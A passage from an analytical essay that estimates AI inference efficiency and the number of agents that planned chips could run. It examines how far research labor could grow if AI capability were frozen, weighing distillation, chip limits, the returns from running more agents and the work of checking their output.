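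Tang and Yang then trained one teacher on branching problems and another on the five missing facts, and distilled each into a copy of the student. They repeated this with four models from three families. The average results were very different:

| What the teacher could add | Test for the student | With this teacher | With a teacher that knew nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching problems | Branching problems of an unseen shape | 79.1% | 0.7% |
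| Five new facts | Single questions about those facts | 13.1% | 0.03% |

So the students had learned a general way of combining results, which they could use on problems of a new shape, but they had learned far fewer of the facts. The test may exaggerate the difference, because an answer about a fact had four digits, all of which had to be right. A student that had learned 60% of the entries would score only about 13%. Still, students scored just 0.5% on chains where every step needed a new fact.

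The loss function probably explains much of this. On-policy distillation weights each token by the student's own probability, so if the student has never learned a fact, the right answer starts with a very low probability and has little effect on training. The student learns that its guess is wrong but gets little help finding the right answer. When Tang and Yang weighted tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead, as in the second method above, students learned many more facts. A developer can fix part of the problem by choosing a different loss, but a small model still has less room for facts, as V4-Flash's low score on factual questions suggested.

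This experiment used simple artificial problems. For real work, the best available comparison is between Luna and Sol, though Luna may not be distilled. Luna scores 50.3% on long professional tasks and Sol scores 52.7%. On long software projects, Luna scores 67.2% and Sol 72.7%. Luna is therefore fairly close to Sol on long tasks of a familiar kind. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, Luna scores 0.2% and Sol 7.8%, although the two are only 2.3 points apart on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5.5, a former flagship, scores only 0.4% on the same puzzles, so size can't be the only reason for Luna's low score.

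The evidence fits Denain's warning that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, but it is too limited to show how brittle they are. Measuring this would require testing small models of different sizes, all trained to imitate the same known larger model, on long tasks that their developers had not trained them for.

### Training a model to reach an old level

Distillation also makes it cheaper to train a new model to a level others have already reached. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several times a year, possibly ten times or more. These figures are for training, so they don't translate directly into cheaper inference. For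 example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers.

The estimates differ so much partly because researchers disagree about whether to count the teacher model's computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale and, in one analysis, tracks the least training computation that any model had needed to reach each level. That minimum fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the researchers considered the method unreliable.

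Their main estimate excludes distilled models because the recorded training computation for such a model covers only its own training. For example, the models distilled from R1 were trained on 800,000 examples. Counting only that training would make strong mathematical reasoning seem to need almost no computation, because it would leave out all the computation DeepSeek used to develop R1.

Whether to exclude distilled models depends on the question. An estimate of how soon a smaller company could match today's best model should include them, because the company may be able to learn from that model. To estimate how fast AI would advance with a fixed amount of computing, researchers should leave them out or add the teacher's share of the cost. Developers often don't reveal whether they used a teacher, so nobody can cleanly separate distilled models from the rest. Ho and colleagues got similar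 results when they put the known distilled models back in, but their "undistilled" group may have contained distilled models too.

Attempts to measure the gain from better algorithms alone give much lower rates. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured gains in its own experiments that were smaller, by a factor of at least 290, than an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years. Most of the measured gain came from the move to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. The gains were much smaller for small models.

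If models catch up at 10-fold a year and algorithms alone contribute 1.6-fold a year, algorithms account for only about a fifth of the fall on a log scale. The rest would come from better data, better choices of model size, more training after the initial stage, and learning from stronger models. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 4-fold a year, between the two rates.

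How well a capability hold could work depends partly on how small models catch up with larger ones. If they mostly need access to a stronger model, governments could slow them by keeping the best models and their outputs inside guarded data centers. If they mostly need published methods and better data, outsiders would keep catching up anyway.

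## Epoch AI's count of the agents that planned chips could run

Cheaper models provide more labor only if there are chips to run them on. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models, or almost 2 billion on a cheap one (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

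### From memory chips to agents

Jason Li, who made the estimate, started with memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and supplies it with the model's parameters, and its limited supply holds back chip production. Li and Bye describe a calculation with three steps:

1. Project how much HBM manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many Nvidia GB300 processors, or equivalent chips, that memory would be enough for.
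3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time.

A GB300 has 288 GB of HBM, according to Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory*, so a billion gigabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million of them. The third step depends heavily on the model. If the memory were enough for 50 million processors, a number chosen only for easy arithmetic, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would mean 38 agents per processor. Its estimate of 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would mean about one per processor.

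Memory is a reasonable way to count chips for inference, but newer HBM is faster, so a gigabyte shipped in 2027 should support more work than one shipped in 2025. Li and Bye also warn that data-center construction could delay the use of these chips, so some shipped in 2027 may not run any agents until 2028.

The number of agents per processor also depends on how fast each agent has to be. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of this for V4 Pro. The test replays sessions of up to 200 turns in which agents fixed problems in public code. It doubles the number of simultaneous agents until they fall below a target speed, then searches for the highest number that still meets it. The targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent. An agent writing nonstop would produce 72,000 tokens an hour at the lowest target and 648,000 at the highest, but the test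 counts either as one agent.

The kind of work also affects how many agents fit on a processor, because agents with longer histories need more memory. Requests in this test average about 27,000 input tokens, but in the coding sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median request to a V4 model had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

Any such count also goes out of date quickly, because Artificial Analysis saw the software settings for V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many V4 Pro agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips at the highest of the three speeds. But Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200, so some of the difference may come from better tuning.

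### Thirty million agents or two billion

The same chips could run 11 to 63 times as many agents with V4 Pro as with the leading models, and 32 to 63 times as many as with Fable 5. The whole difference comes from the computing power each agent needs, which is low for V4 Pro because its design is so sparse.

This gap would measure efficiency only if V4 Pro could do the same work as Fable 5, which it probably can't. On a retrieval test with very long texts, V4 Pro scored well below Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If V4 Pro needs four times as many agent-hours as Fable 5 for some job, its advantage on that job shrinks to between 8- and 16-fold. If it can't do the job at all, being able to run 1.9 billion copies gives it no advantage.

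The count for Fable 5 is also harder to check, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size and outsiders can't run it on their own chips. Inferring its computing needs from its price would count part of Anthropic's profit as computing, and so give too few agents.

The gap gives a sense of what future efficiency gains would be worth. If somebody trained a model as good as Fable 5 and as cheap to run as V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents of that quality. Costs would take 16 to 19 months to fall that far at Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year, or three to three and a half years at the 3.2-fold annual rate that the MIT group attributes to algorithms. The slower rate is more appropriate here because the chips stay the same and thinner profit margins don't add agents.

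### Converting agents into workers

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40. By this conversion, the range for leading models is equivalent to roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, and 1.9 billion V4 Pro agents are equivalent to 8 billion, about the world's population.

These figures are based only on hours worked. Li and Bye point out that agents can also work much faster than people. An agent generating 60 tokens a second writes about 45 words a second. If it finishes in ten minutes what takes an employee an hour, it does the work of about 25 employees instead of 4.2.

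Lower quality has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark tests whether models can automate AI research, and Stewart's short answer is "not yet". When Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, it similarly warned that people could still do many tasks that AI couldn't do with any amount of computing power.

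Agents also spend time waiting for a program to run, an experiment to finish or a person to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* specifies that every simulated agent stays active for the whole test, which is unrealistic for research. But waiting doesn't have to waste much computing power, because the chips can serve other agents in the meantime. Waiting reduces total output only when the chips are idle, for example at night if most customers are asleep.

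Other uses of the chips may reduce the count much more. Companies need chips to train models, run experiments and answer ordinary chatbot questions, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. In their revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. If agents had 20% of the chips, there would be 28 to 144 million workers instead of 140 to 720 million, and only some of them would do research.

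### What an hour of AI work costs

Li and Bye estimate that selling this 20% at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. This range may correspond to the range of agent counts for Fable 5, since the upper figure in each is about twice the lower one. If so, a fifth of 30 million agents would supply about 53 billion agent-hours a year, and revenue of $2.6 trillion would mean a price of about $50 an hour. The upper figures give the same price.

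A reader of Li and Bye's article objected that prices fall by about half each quarter, so estimating revenue at today's prices is a big assumption. The objection applies only to the part of the price decline that comes from lower profit margins. If a model needs half as much computing and sells for half the price, the same chips can run twice as many agents and earn just as much, provided enough customers want them.

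An agent at $50 an hour looks cheap next to the $120 an hour that Ord used for a human engineer. But an agent and an engineer don't get the same amount done in an hour, so it is better to compare what each costs for the same task:

fraction of human cost = AI's bill for the task ÷ a person's pay for the same task

A task that takes the engineer an hour costs $120. An agent that does it in ten minutes costs $8.33, or 7% of the human cost. If the agent needs three attempts, the cost is $25, or 21%. If the engineer then spends 15 minutes checking the result, that adds $30 and brings the total to $55, or 46%. Making the agent cheaper can then cut the total by less than half, because $30 of it is for the engineer's time.

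Ord's figures for o3 already allow this comparison, though they leave out the cost of checking. They come from METR's test tasks, which include machine-learning work. At its most economical task length, o3 cost $40, a third of the engineer's pay for the same work. On its longest tasks it cost $350, almost three times that pay.

If a ten-hour task costs ten times as much as a one-hour task for both a person and an AI, the AI's cost as a fraction of the person's stays the same, so a higher bill for a longer task doesn't by itself mean that AI is losing its advantage. The fraction rises when a model nears the limit of its ability and needs more and more computing for each additional hour of human work. A laboratory could therefore get the cheapest research labor by dividing its research, where possible, into tasks well within its agents' ability.

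### Growth from chips and growth from efficiency

Epoch AI's count applies to one set of chips and today's models. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how quickly such a count could grow. They multiply two yearly rates:

growth in the number of agents = growth in computing power for inference × growth in inference efficiency = 2.5 × 10 = 25

The first rate comes mainly from the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the share used for inference stays constant. As a check, they assume that AI companies' revenue roughly doubles each year and that computing power per dollar rises 1.35-fold, which together give 2.7-fold growth a year.

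The second rate comes from prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 64.8% on the MMLU knowledge test. By early 2025, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 73%, cost about 4 cents per million tokens. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this 500-fold drop as around 10-fold a year, but over the roughly 27 months between the two prices it is closer to 15-fold. Most of the drop had happened by September 2024, when one company sold the same Llama model for 5 cents per million input tokens and 8 cents per million output tokens. From then until March 2025, the price fell at a rate of only about 2.5-fold a year.

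MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a theoretical reason to expect inference costs to fall 10-fold a year. Effective training compute, which combines training computation with gains from better algorithms, was growing about 10-fold a year. They suggest that each doubling roughly halves the cost of inference at a given capability. However, they give a less favorable rule for language models in a footnote. Making a model *X* times smaller, and reducing its training data by the same factor, cuts training computation by a factor of *X*². A 10-fold gain in effective training compute would then make inference only about 3.2 (√10) times cheaper. This happens to match the MIT group's later estimate for algorithms on science questions.

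There is another reason to think that 25-fold is too high. Better chips lower the price of tokens, and they also increase the world's computing power, so multiplying the two rates counts the improvement in chips twice. To avoid this, the efficiency rate should exclude hardware. The table does this for several estimates, using the 1.35-fold gain in computing per dollar, except that the MIT group had already made its own adjustment of 1.43:

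| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Fall without better chips | Yearly growth in agents, with 2.5 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 | 7.4 | 19 |
| Roodman, cheapest model per question | 13 | 9.6 | 24 |
| *The Price of Progress*, open-weight models on science questions | 4.6 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, price per token at constant quality | 3.4 | 2.5 | 6 |

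The MIT estimate is probably the best of these for counting agents, because a price war would show up in the others as an efficiency gain.

More recent data suggest that computing power has grown at least as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the capacity sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For agents, the growth rate of computing power could be the 4.6-fold a year that Li found. That figure includes improvements in memory and connections, so the MIT estimate has to exclude them, which could lower it to about 2-fold. Together, these rates would make the number of agents grow about 9-fold a year, close to the 8-fold in the table.

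MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that better training after the initial stage could raise growth in research effort from 25-fold to 75-fold a year. At a fixed capability level, this would be another double count, because the prices they compare are for finished models, whose scores already benefit from that training.

Under any of these corrections, AI research effort still grows much faster than human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year and describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster, which is 2,400% divided by 4%. In log points the ratio is about 80. Even at 8-fold growth a year, the number of agents would double every four months, while the number of human researchers would take almost 18 years.

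In their conservative scenario, computing power for inference doubles and efficiency grows 2.5-fold each year for the decade after AI matches human researchers. Together these give 5-fold growth a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. Efficiency alone would have to improve almost 10,000-fold, and the price data cover too few years to show whether it can.

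## How fast research labor could grow if capability were frozen

Epoch AI's count of future agents assumes that manufacturers will ship many more chips. Suppose instead that a laboratory gets no new chips, freezes capability at today's level and works only on efficiency. If it has 1,000 processors that can each run ten agents at once, it starts with 10,000 agents. How much that number could grow depends on what the freeze permits and on how much of the past fall in prices one laboratory could repeat.

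### Proposals for a hold

*AI 2040*, the full text of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, describes such a hold in the most detail. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year during the pause, and that governments cap growth at one doubling a year through tradable limits on computing power. If computing power doubles every year, efficiency contributes at most one more doubling. That is a modest assumption compared with the MIT group's estimate of about 3.2-fold a year from better algorithms.

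The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler policy that the US government could impose alone. Companies would have to stop improving their best models, including the ones they use internally. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. The AI Futures Project lists continued gains in inference efficiency among the biggest pitfalls of this approach. The same gains would help a laboratory that wants more research labor.

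But a laboratory that had to use every chip to serve customers could run no agents for its own research. A second option in the same proposal reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. With a quarter of its chips, the example laboratory would start with 2,500 agents. If that number grew 3.2-fold a year, it would be back to 10,000 in about 14 months.

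Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much less than this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but favors slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a reply for the AI Futures Project, says that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and that making the risk very small probably takes many years.

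### Three rules

"Stopping at today's capability" could mean at least three different things:

- **Frozen weights.** The laboratory keeps running the same model and may only change how it runs it.
- **Frozen score.** It may train new models that are cheaper to run, as long as none scores higher than today's best. Stronger models may exist elsewhere, and it may learn from them.
- **Frozen score, no stronger teacher.** It may train cheaper models, but nobody anywhere builds a stronger one.

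| Saving | Frozen weights | Frozen score | Frozen score, no stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better batching, caching and scheduling | yes | yes | yes |
| Rounding the existing weights to fewer bits | yes | yes | yes |
| Retraining the model to tolerate rounding or to skip earlier text | no | yes | yes |
| A smaller or sparser model taught by today's best | no | yes | yes |
| A small model taught by a better one than today's | no | yes | no |
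| New chips | no | no | no |

The last row follows from the constant stock of chips. Some cases are unclear, such as speculative decoding, which doesn't change the main model but may need a new small model to draft tokens. A rule about frozen weights would need to specify whether that is allowed.

With frozen weights, the savings are probably a one-time gain of a few-fold. In the tests of DeepSeek-R1, new software doubled the output of Nvidia's B200 chips at some speeds within four months, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers raised the GB300's output about 1.5-fold. A laboratory that got both gains in full could run three times as many agents. One that already served its model well at 4 bits would gain little, as the unchanged results for the older H200 suggest.

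The difference between the other two rules depends on who else stops. A company that stopped alone could still learn from its rivals' newer models, if it could get access to them. Under a worldwide hold, which Plan A aims for, no company would have a stronger model to learn from. All the price data in earlier sections come from a period when stronger models kept appearing, so they fit the case of a company stopping alone better than a worldwide hold.

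### Savings a laboratory can't repeat

Market prices fell partly because sellers accepted thinner margins and partly because chips improved, and the example laboratory gains from neither. Epoch AI's reported 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for running agents doesn't apply to the laboratory either, because that growth came entirely from newer and more numerous chips.

Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year includes the effects of both hardware and competition. Dividing it by the 1.43-fold yearly gain the MIT group attributes to hardware leaves 9.1-fold. Dividing again by the group's estimates for competition, 1.15 on science questions and 2.5 on mathematics, leaves 7.9-fold and 3.6-fold. This calculation mixes two sets of data, and both competition estimates are very uncertain, but it suggests that 13-fold is much too high for a laboratory whose chips stay constant. The 3.2-fold rate is a better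 starting point because it already excludes hardware and is meant to exclude competition.

### One year and two years

If efficiency improves by a factor *F* each year, the laboratory has *F* times as many agents after one year and *F*² times as many after two.

The pace will probably slow, however. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls much more slowly once the score is two years old. In log points, the later pace is about 36% of the initial one. If the pace declines steadily to 36% over two years, its average is 84% of the initial pace in the first year and 68% over both years. The number of agents then grows by *F*^0.84 in one year and by *F*^1.36 in two:

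| Assumption | Growth after one year | Growth after two years | Agents after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold a year, steady | 3.2 | 10 | 102,000 |
| 3.2-fold a year at first, then slowing | 2.7 | 4.9 | 49,000 |
| 13-fold a year, steady | 13 | 169 | 1.7 million |
| 13-fold a year at first, then slowing | 8.6 | 33 | 330,000 |

Every row is an extrapolation. The 3.2-fold rate comes from about 18 months of prices for open-weight models, and the 13-fold rate comes from about three years of benchmark costs. No laboratory has ever held its capability constant while researchers measured its efficiency. The rows with a slowing rate also assume that the decline in a laboratory's costs would slow as the decline in market prices did. For a capability level that models have only just reached, costs might initially fall faster than either rate. Epoch AI's curve starts at 75-fold a year, but high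 early margins may explain part of that.

A six-week delay like Anthropic's would allow research labor to grow 1.14-fold at the lower rate and 1.34-fold at the higher one. Such a delay gives time for security work but adds very little labor.

The two slowing rows are a poor guide to a ten-year hold, because the total depends heavily on the pace after the second year. In the 3.2-fold case, if the pace stays at its two-year level of about 1.5-fold a year, the laboratory has about 140 times as many agents after ten years. If the pace keeps shrinking to 36% of its previous value every two years, the total levels off at about 11 times the starting number. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario required an almost 10,000-fold increase.

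### Reasons to expect slower growth

Losing stronger models to distill from could matter a lot. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model did far better when it learned from R1 than when it learned by trial and error, and one blog post on algorithmic progress attributes most of the 3-fold rate to distillation. The AI Futures Project similarly expects slower progress at the American frontier to slow Chinese companies, partly because they would have weaker models to distill from.

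Under a worldwide hold, distillation still works, but the student has to match its own teacher. None of the six models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers matched R1, although the better ones came close in mathematics. In the market, a small model usually has to match only last year's flagship, and its developer may have this year's flagship to teach it. If stronger teachers account for half of the 3.2-fold annual rate on a log scale, the rate without them would be about 1.8-fold a year.

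A laboratory could partly make up for this by letting today's best model think for much longer, discarding the wrong answers and training the student model on the rest. The teacher's weights would not change, but the answers used for training would be better than its ordinary ones. This works best for problems with checkable answers.

Easy savings may also run out. A laboratory can reduce numerical precision from 16 bits to 4 only once, and DeepSeek has already removed most of the extra arithmetic for long texts. However, market prices may level off before reaching the technical limit, because companies lose interest in an old capability level.

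Developers may also give up efficiency on purpose during a hold. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a LessWrong post, argues that a verified slowdown would let them accept large efficiency losses for safety. For example, they could ban models that reason in a form people can't read, and make up the lost performance with more compute. The AI Futures Project mentions companies agreeing on safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. At a steady 3.2-fold gain a year, a laboratory that made this change would need two years to get back to its original number of agents.

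### Agents that make agents cheaper

The main argument for faster growth is that the agents can do efficiency research themselves. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes a loop in fully automated AI research in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. The loop does not require any single agent to become smarter, so it could operate during a hold.

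There is some direct evidence that AI can do this work. The company doubleAI reports that its automated system tripled the peak output of standard serving software on the same chips. Serving software is a particularly good target for automation because a program can measure tokens per second in minutes and check that the answers haven't changed. Testing methods for training a smaller model of equal ability takes longer and uses many more chips.

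Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for the loop to sustain itself. Naam admits that this could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI. The estimate covers AI improving AI in general, including through smarter models. If capability is frozen, only the number of agents can grow, so the loop should be weaker still unless efficiency is unusually easy to improve.

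### How much research more agents produce

Ten times as many agents won't do ten times as much research if they repeat each other's work or wait for the same equipment. Economists often describe this with an exponent:

R = N^λ

*N* is the number of workers relative to the start, *R* is the pace of research relative to the start, and λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides. With λ = 1, doubling the workers doubles the pace. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many workers to double the pace. This is what the two-year growth figures would mean for research:

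| Growth in agents | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9-fold | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 169-fold | 169 | 13 | 1.7 |

At λ = 0.1, it hardly matters whether efficiency grows at the slow rate or the fast one.

Trammell gives no value for λ and says the limits on parallel research have barely been studied, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence. The lowest value in the table is close to an estimate based on two figures from OpenAI. According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Treating tokens as labor and experiments as output gives λ = ln 1.6 / ln 124, or about 0.1.

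That is probably too low. The researchers may have used many of those tokens for writing, reading and analysis, and the experiments may have become better or larger. The company's supply of chips also limits how many experiments it can run, no matter how many agents design them. But it is hard to see how a λ near 1 could produce such numbers.

A smaller example shows even worse returns from adding agents. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* (Khailo, 2026), a programmer's account of several years of coding, reports about 14,000 lines of code a month by hand, over 70,000 with four agents and about 67,000 with eight. λ was therefore slightly negative between four agents and eight. This is only one person's output, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but the result points to a real bottleneck, since the same person had to direct all eight agents.

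The exponent λ also affects whether agents can keep making themselves cheaper. Suppose they do all the efficiency research, and there are 3.2 times as many after a year. In the slowing case, the age of the capability level alone would by then cut the pace of savings to 68% of its starting value. The additional agents make up for this only if 3.2^λ is more than 1/0.68, which requires a λ above about a third. Savings would therefore still slow down at λ = 0.1 but speed up, at least for a while, at λ = 0.5. This may be too optimistic, because the slowdown Epoch AI measured happened while the industry's research effort was growing.

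Trammell objects to the formula itself, because with any constant λ above zero, enough workers could make research arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to see the result of one improvement before choosing the next. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on research speed, which depends on the tools for dividing up work and combining the results. Agents might raise the ceiling a lot immediately, since they can share notes and code without years of training, but after that it rises only as fast as the tools improve.

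### Chips for experiments

A fixed supply of chips also limits research because agents and experiments must share it. Suppose the laboratory gives 500 processors to its agents and 500 to experiments. If the number of agents each processor can run grows 3.2-fold a year, the first 500 will run about 51,000 agents after two years, up from 5,000. The other 500 will still do only as much computing as before, so each agent will have a tenth of the initial experimental capacity per agent.

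The laboratory could then move processors from agents to experiments. If it kept 100 for agents, it would still have twice as many agents as at the start, and the other 900 would give experiments 1.8 times as much computing power as before. Even if it moved every processor to experiments, their computing power would only double.

How much this limits growth depends on the type of research. Many safety experiments mostly involve running a model and studying what it does, so they get cheaper as inference does. Experiments that train models get cheaper only if training does too. Some steps must also happen in sequence. Trammell notes that more chips allow more experiments to run in parallel but don't shorten any of them. Theoretical work needs few experiments, so it would gain the most from extra agents, provided they are good at it.

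### Checking the results

*The Orchestration Tax is You*, a blog post about programming with agents, points out that a person can start an agent with a sentence but then has to check its work and reconcile it with what the other agents did. Running 10,000 agents all week gives the laboratory 1.68 million agent-hours. If a result worth checking takes 20 agent-hours and a person needs 15 minutes to check it, the laboratory needs about 525 full-time checkers, and more than 5,000 after tenfold growth.

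People could check a sample of the work, or let other agents do most of the checking. That works for a program that must pass a test, or a proof that a computer can verify. It works much less well for research on whether AI systems can be trusted, where the question may be whether an agent's approval is reliable. A laboratory that froze capability would get most of its extra labor in subjects with automatic checks, which may not be the subjects that justified the freeze.

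### Naam's doubts about swarms

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents mostly adds speed. Many problems get solved sooner, but the agents' ability to solve harder ones rises quickly at first, then hardly at all, and may stop rising. Naam finds that studies predicting an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than the available experiments show. When extrapolated to a billion agents, the assumed and measured gains differ by orders of magnitude. Such a long extrapolation can't be reliable, and Naam acknowledges that there are few experiments so far and that better ways of organizing agents could change the results.

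Trammell suggests that this pattern arises because copies of one model share the same biases. Even a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Freezing the weights is therefore the worst rule for research as well as for efficiency, because every agent would be a copy of the same model. A laboratory allowed to train new models could deliberately make them different from one another.

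Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, was unsure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so fast. That doubt doesn't apply during a capability hold, when the models don't improve and the number of agents is almost all the laboratory has to work with. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) later doubted that this is the right debate about AI safety at all.

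Supporters of swarms can point to stronger evidence in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Press reports credit the solution to some 10,000 agents. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, goes further and argues that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can do together rather than what a single model can do. A major proof is hard to explain by speed alone. But a computer can check the answer to this problem, so the swarm could try many approaches and recognize the one that worked. Nobody can say how much using 10,000 agents helped without knowing how 100 would have done on the same problem.

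Trammell suggests testing this by giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed amount of time. The experiment could show at what group size the agents start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Adding more agents helps little with a job that none of them can do well enough. Epoch AI tested this on its own work in two rounds in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do, and people graded the results by the standards for human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models,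 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of capability.

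The failures on research tasks matter most for a hold. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that runs ten times as many agents gets few new ideas if they all reuse the same ones, and agents that can't recognize better work can't take over much of the checking. Epoch AI is one small organization, though, and its tasks are mostly analysis and communication. Agents may do better at the engineering that takes up much of AI research.

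Other evidence is more favorable to the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more freelance projects than their predecessors to a standard a paying client would accept. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published a week before Epoch AI's November results, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick also describes important areas where it falls well behind people, and notes that computer tasks are only part of most jobs. Mollick and Hong may therefore disagree more about how much the model's weaknesses matter than about what it can do.

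If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude Fable score rose from 65% to 82% with a single update. A laboratory that froze its capability just before such an update would miss an improvement that extra copies might not make up for, however many it ran, so the date of the freeze could easily matter more than two years of efficiency gains.

### Spending the savings on harder problems

The laboratory can use its savings to let each agent think longer instead of running more agents, or to have many agents attempt the same problem and keep the best answer. Either one raises what the laboratory can do without changing the model. *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recommends parallel agents as a way to improve performance in addition to more training and longer reasoning.

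Longer reasoning can greatly improve a model's performance. Ord estimates that a 100-fold increase in reasoning raised one model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. If inference costs fell steadily by a factor of 3.2 a year, a laboratory could afford that increase on its original budget after four years. If they fell by a factor of 13 a year, it would take less than two.

For repeated attempts, the effect is easy to calculate if the attempts are independent and the laboratory can recognize a correct answer. With probability *p* of success on one attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

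| Attempts for the original price of one | Problem solved 10% of the time | Problem solved 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 169 | almost 100% | 82% |

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gains from repeated attempts are smaller than they would be if the attempts were independent. The gains are close to zero where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and Erol and colleagues found that taking the most common answer is a poor substitute for being able to check. The gains are therefore largest for tasks that can be checked automatically, such as proving theorems, speeding up code, and breaking into computers, where an attack either works or doesn't. Safety research that depends on judgment would gain less than some of the dangerous abilities that a hold is supposed to contain.

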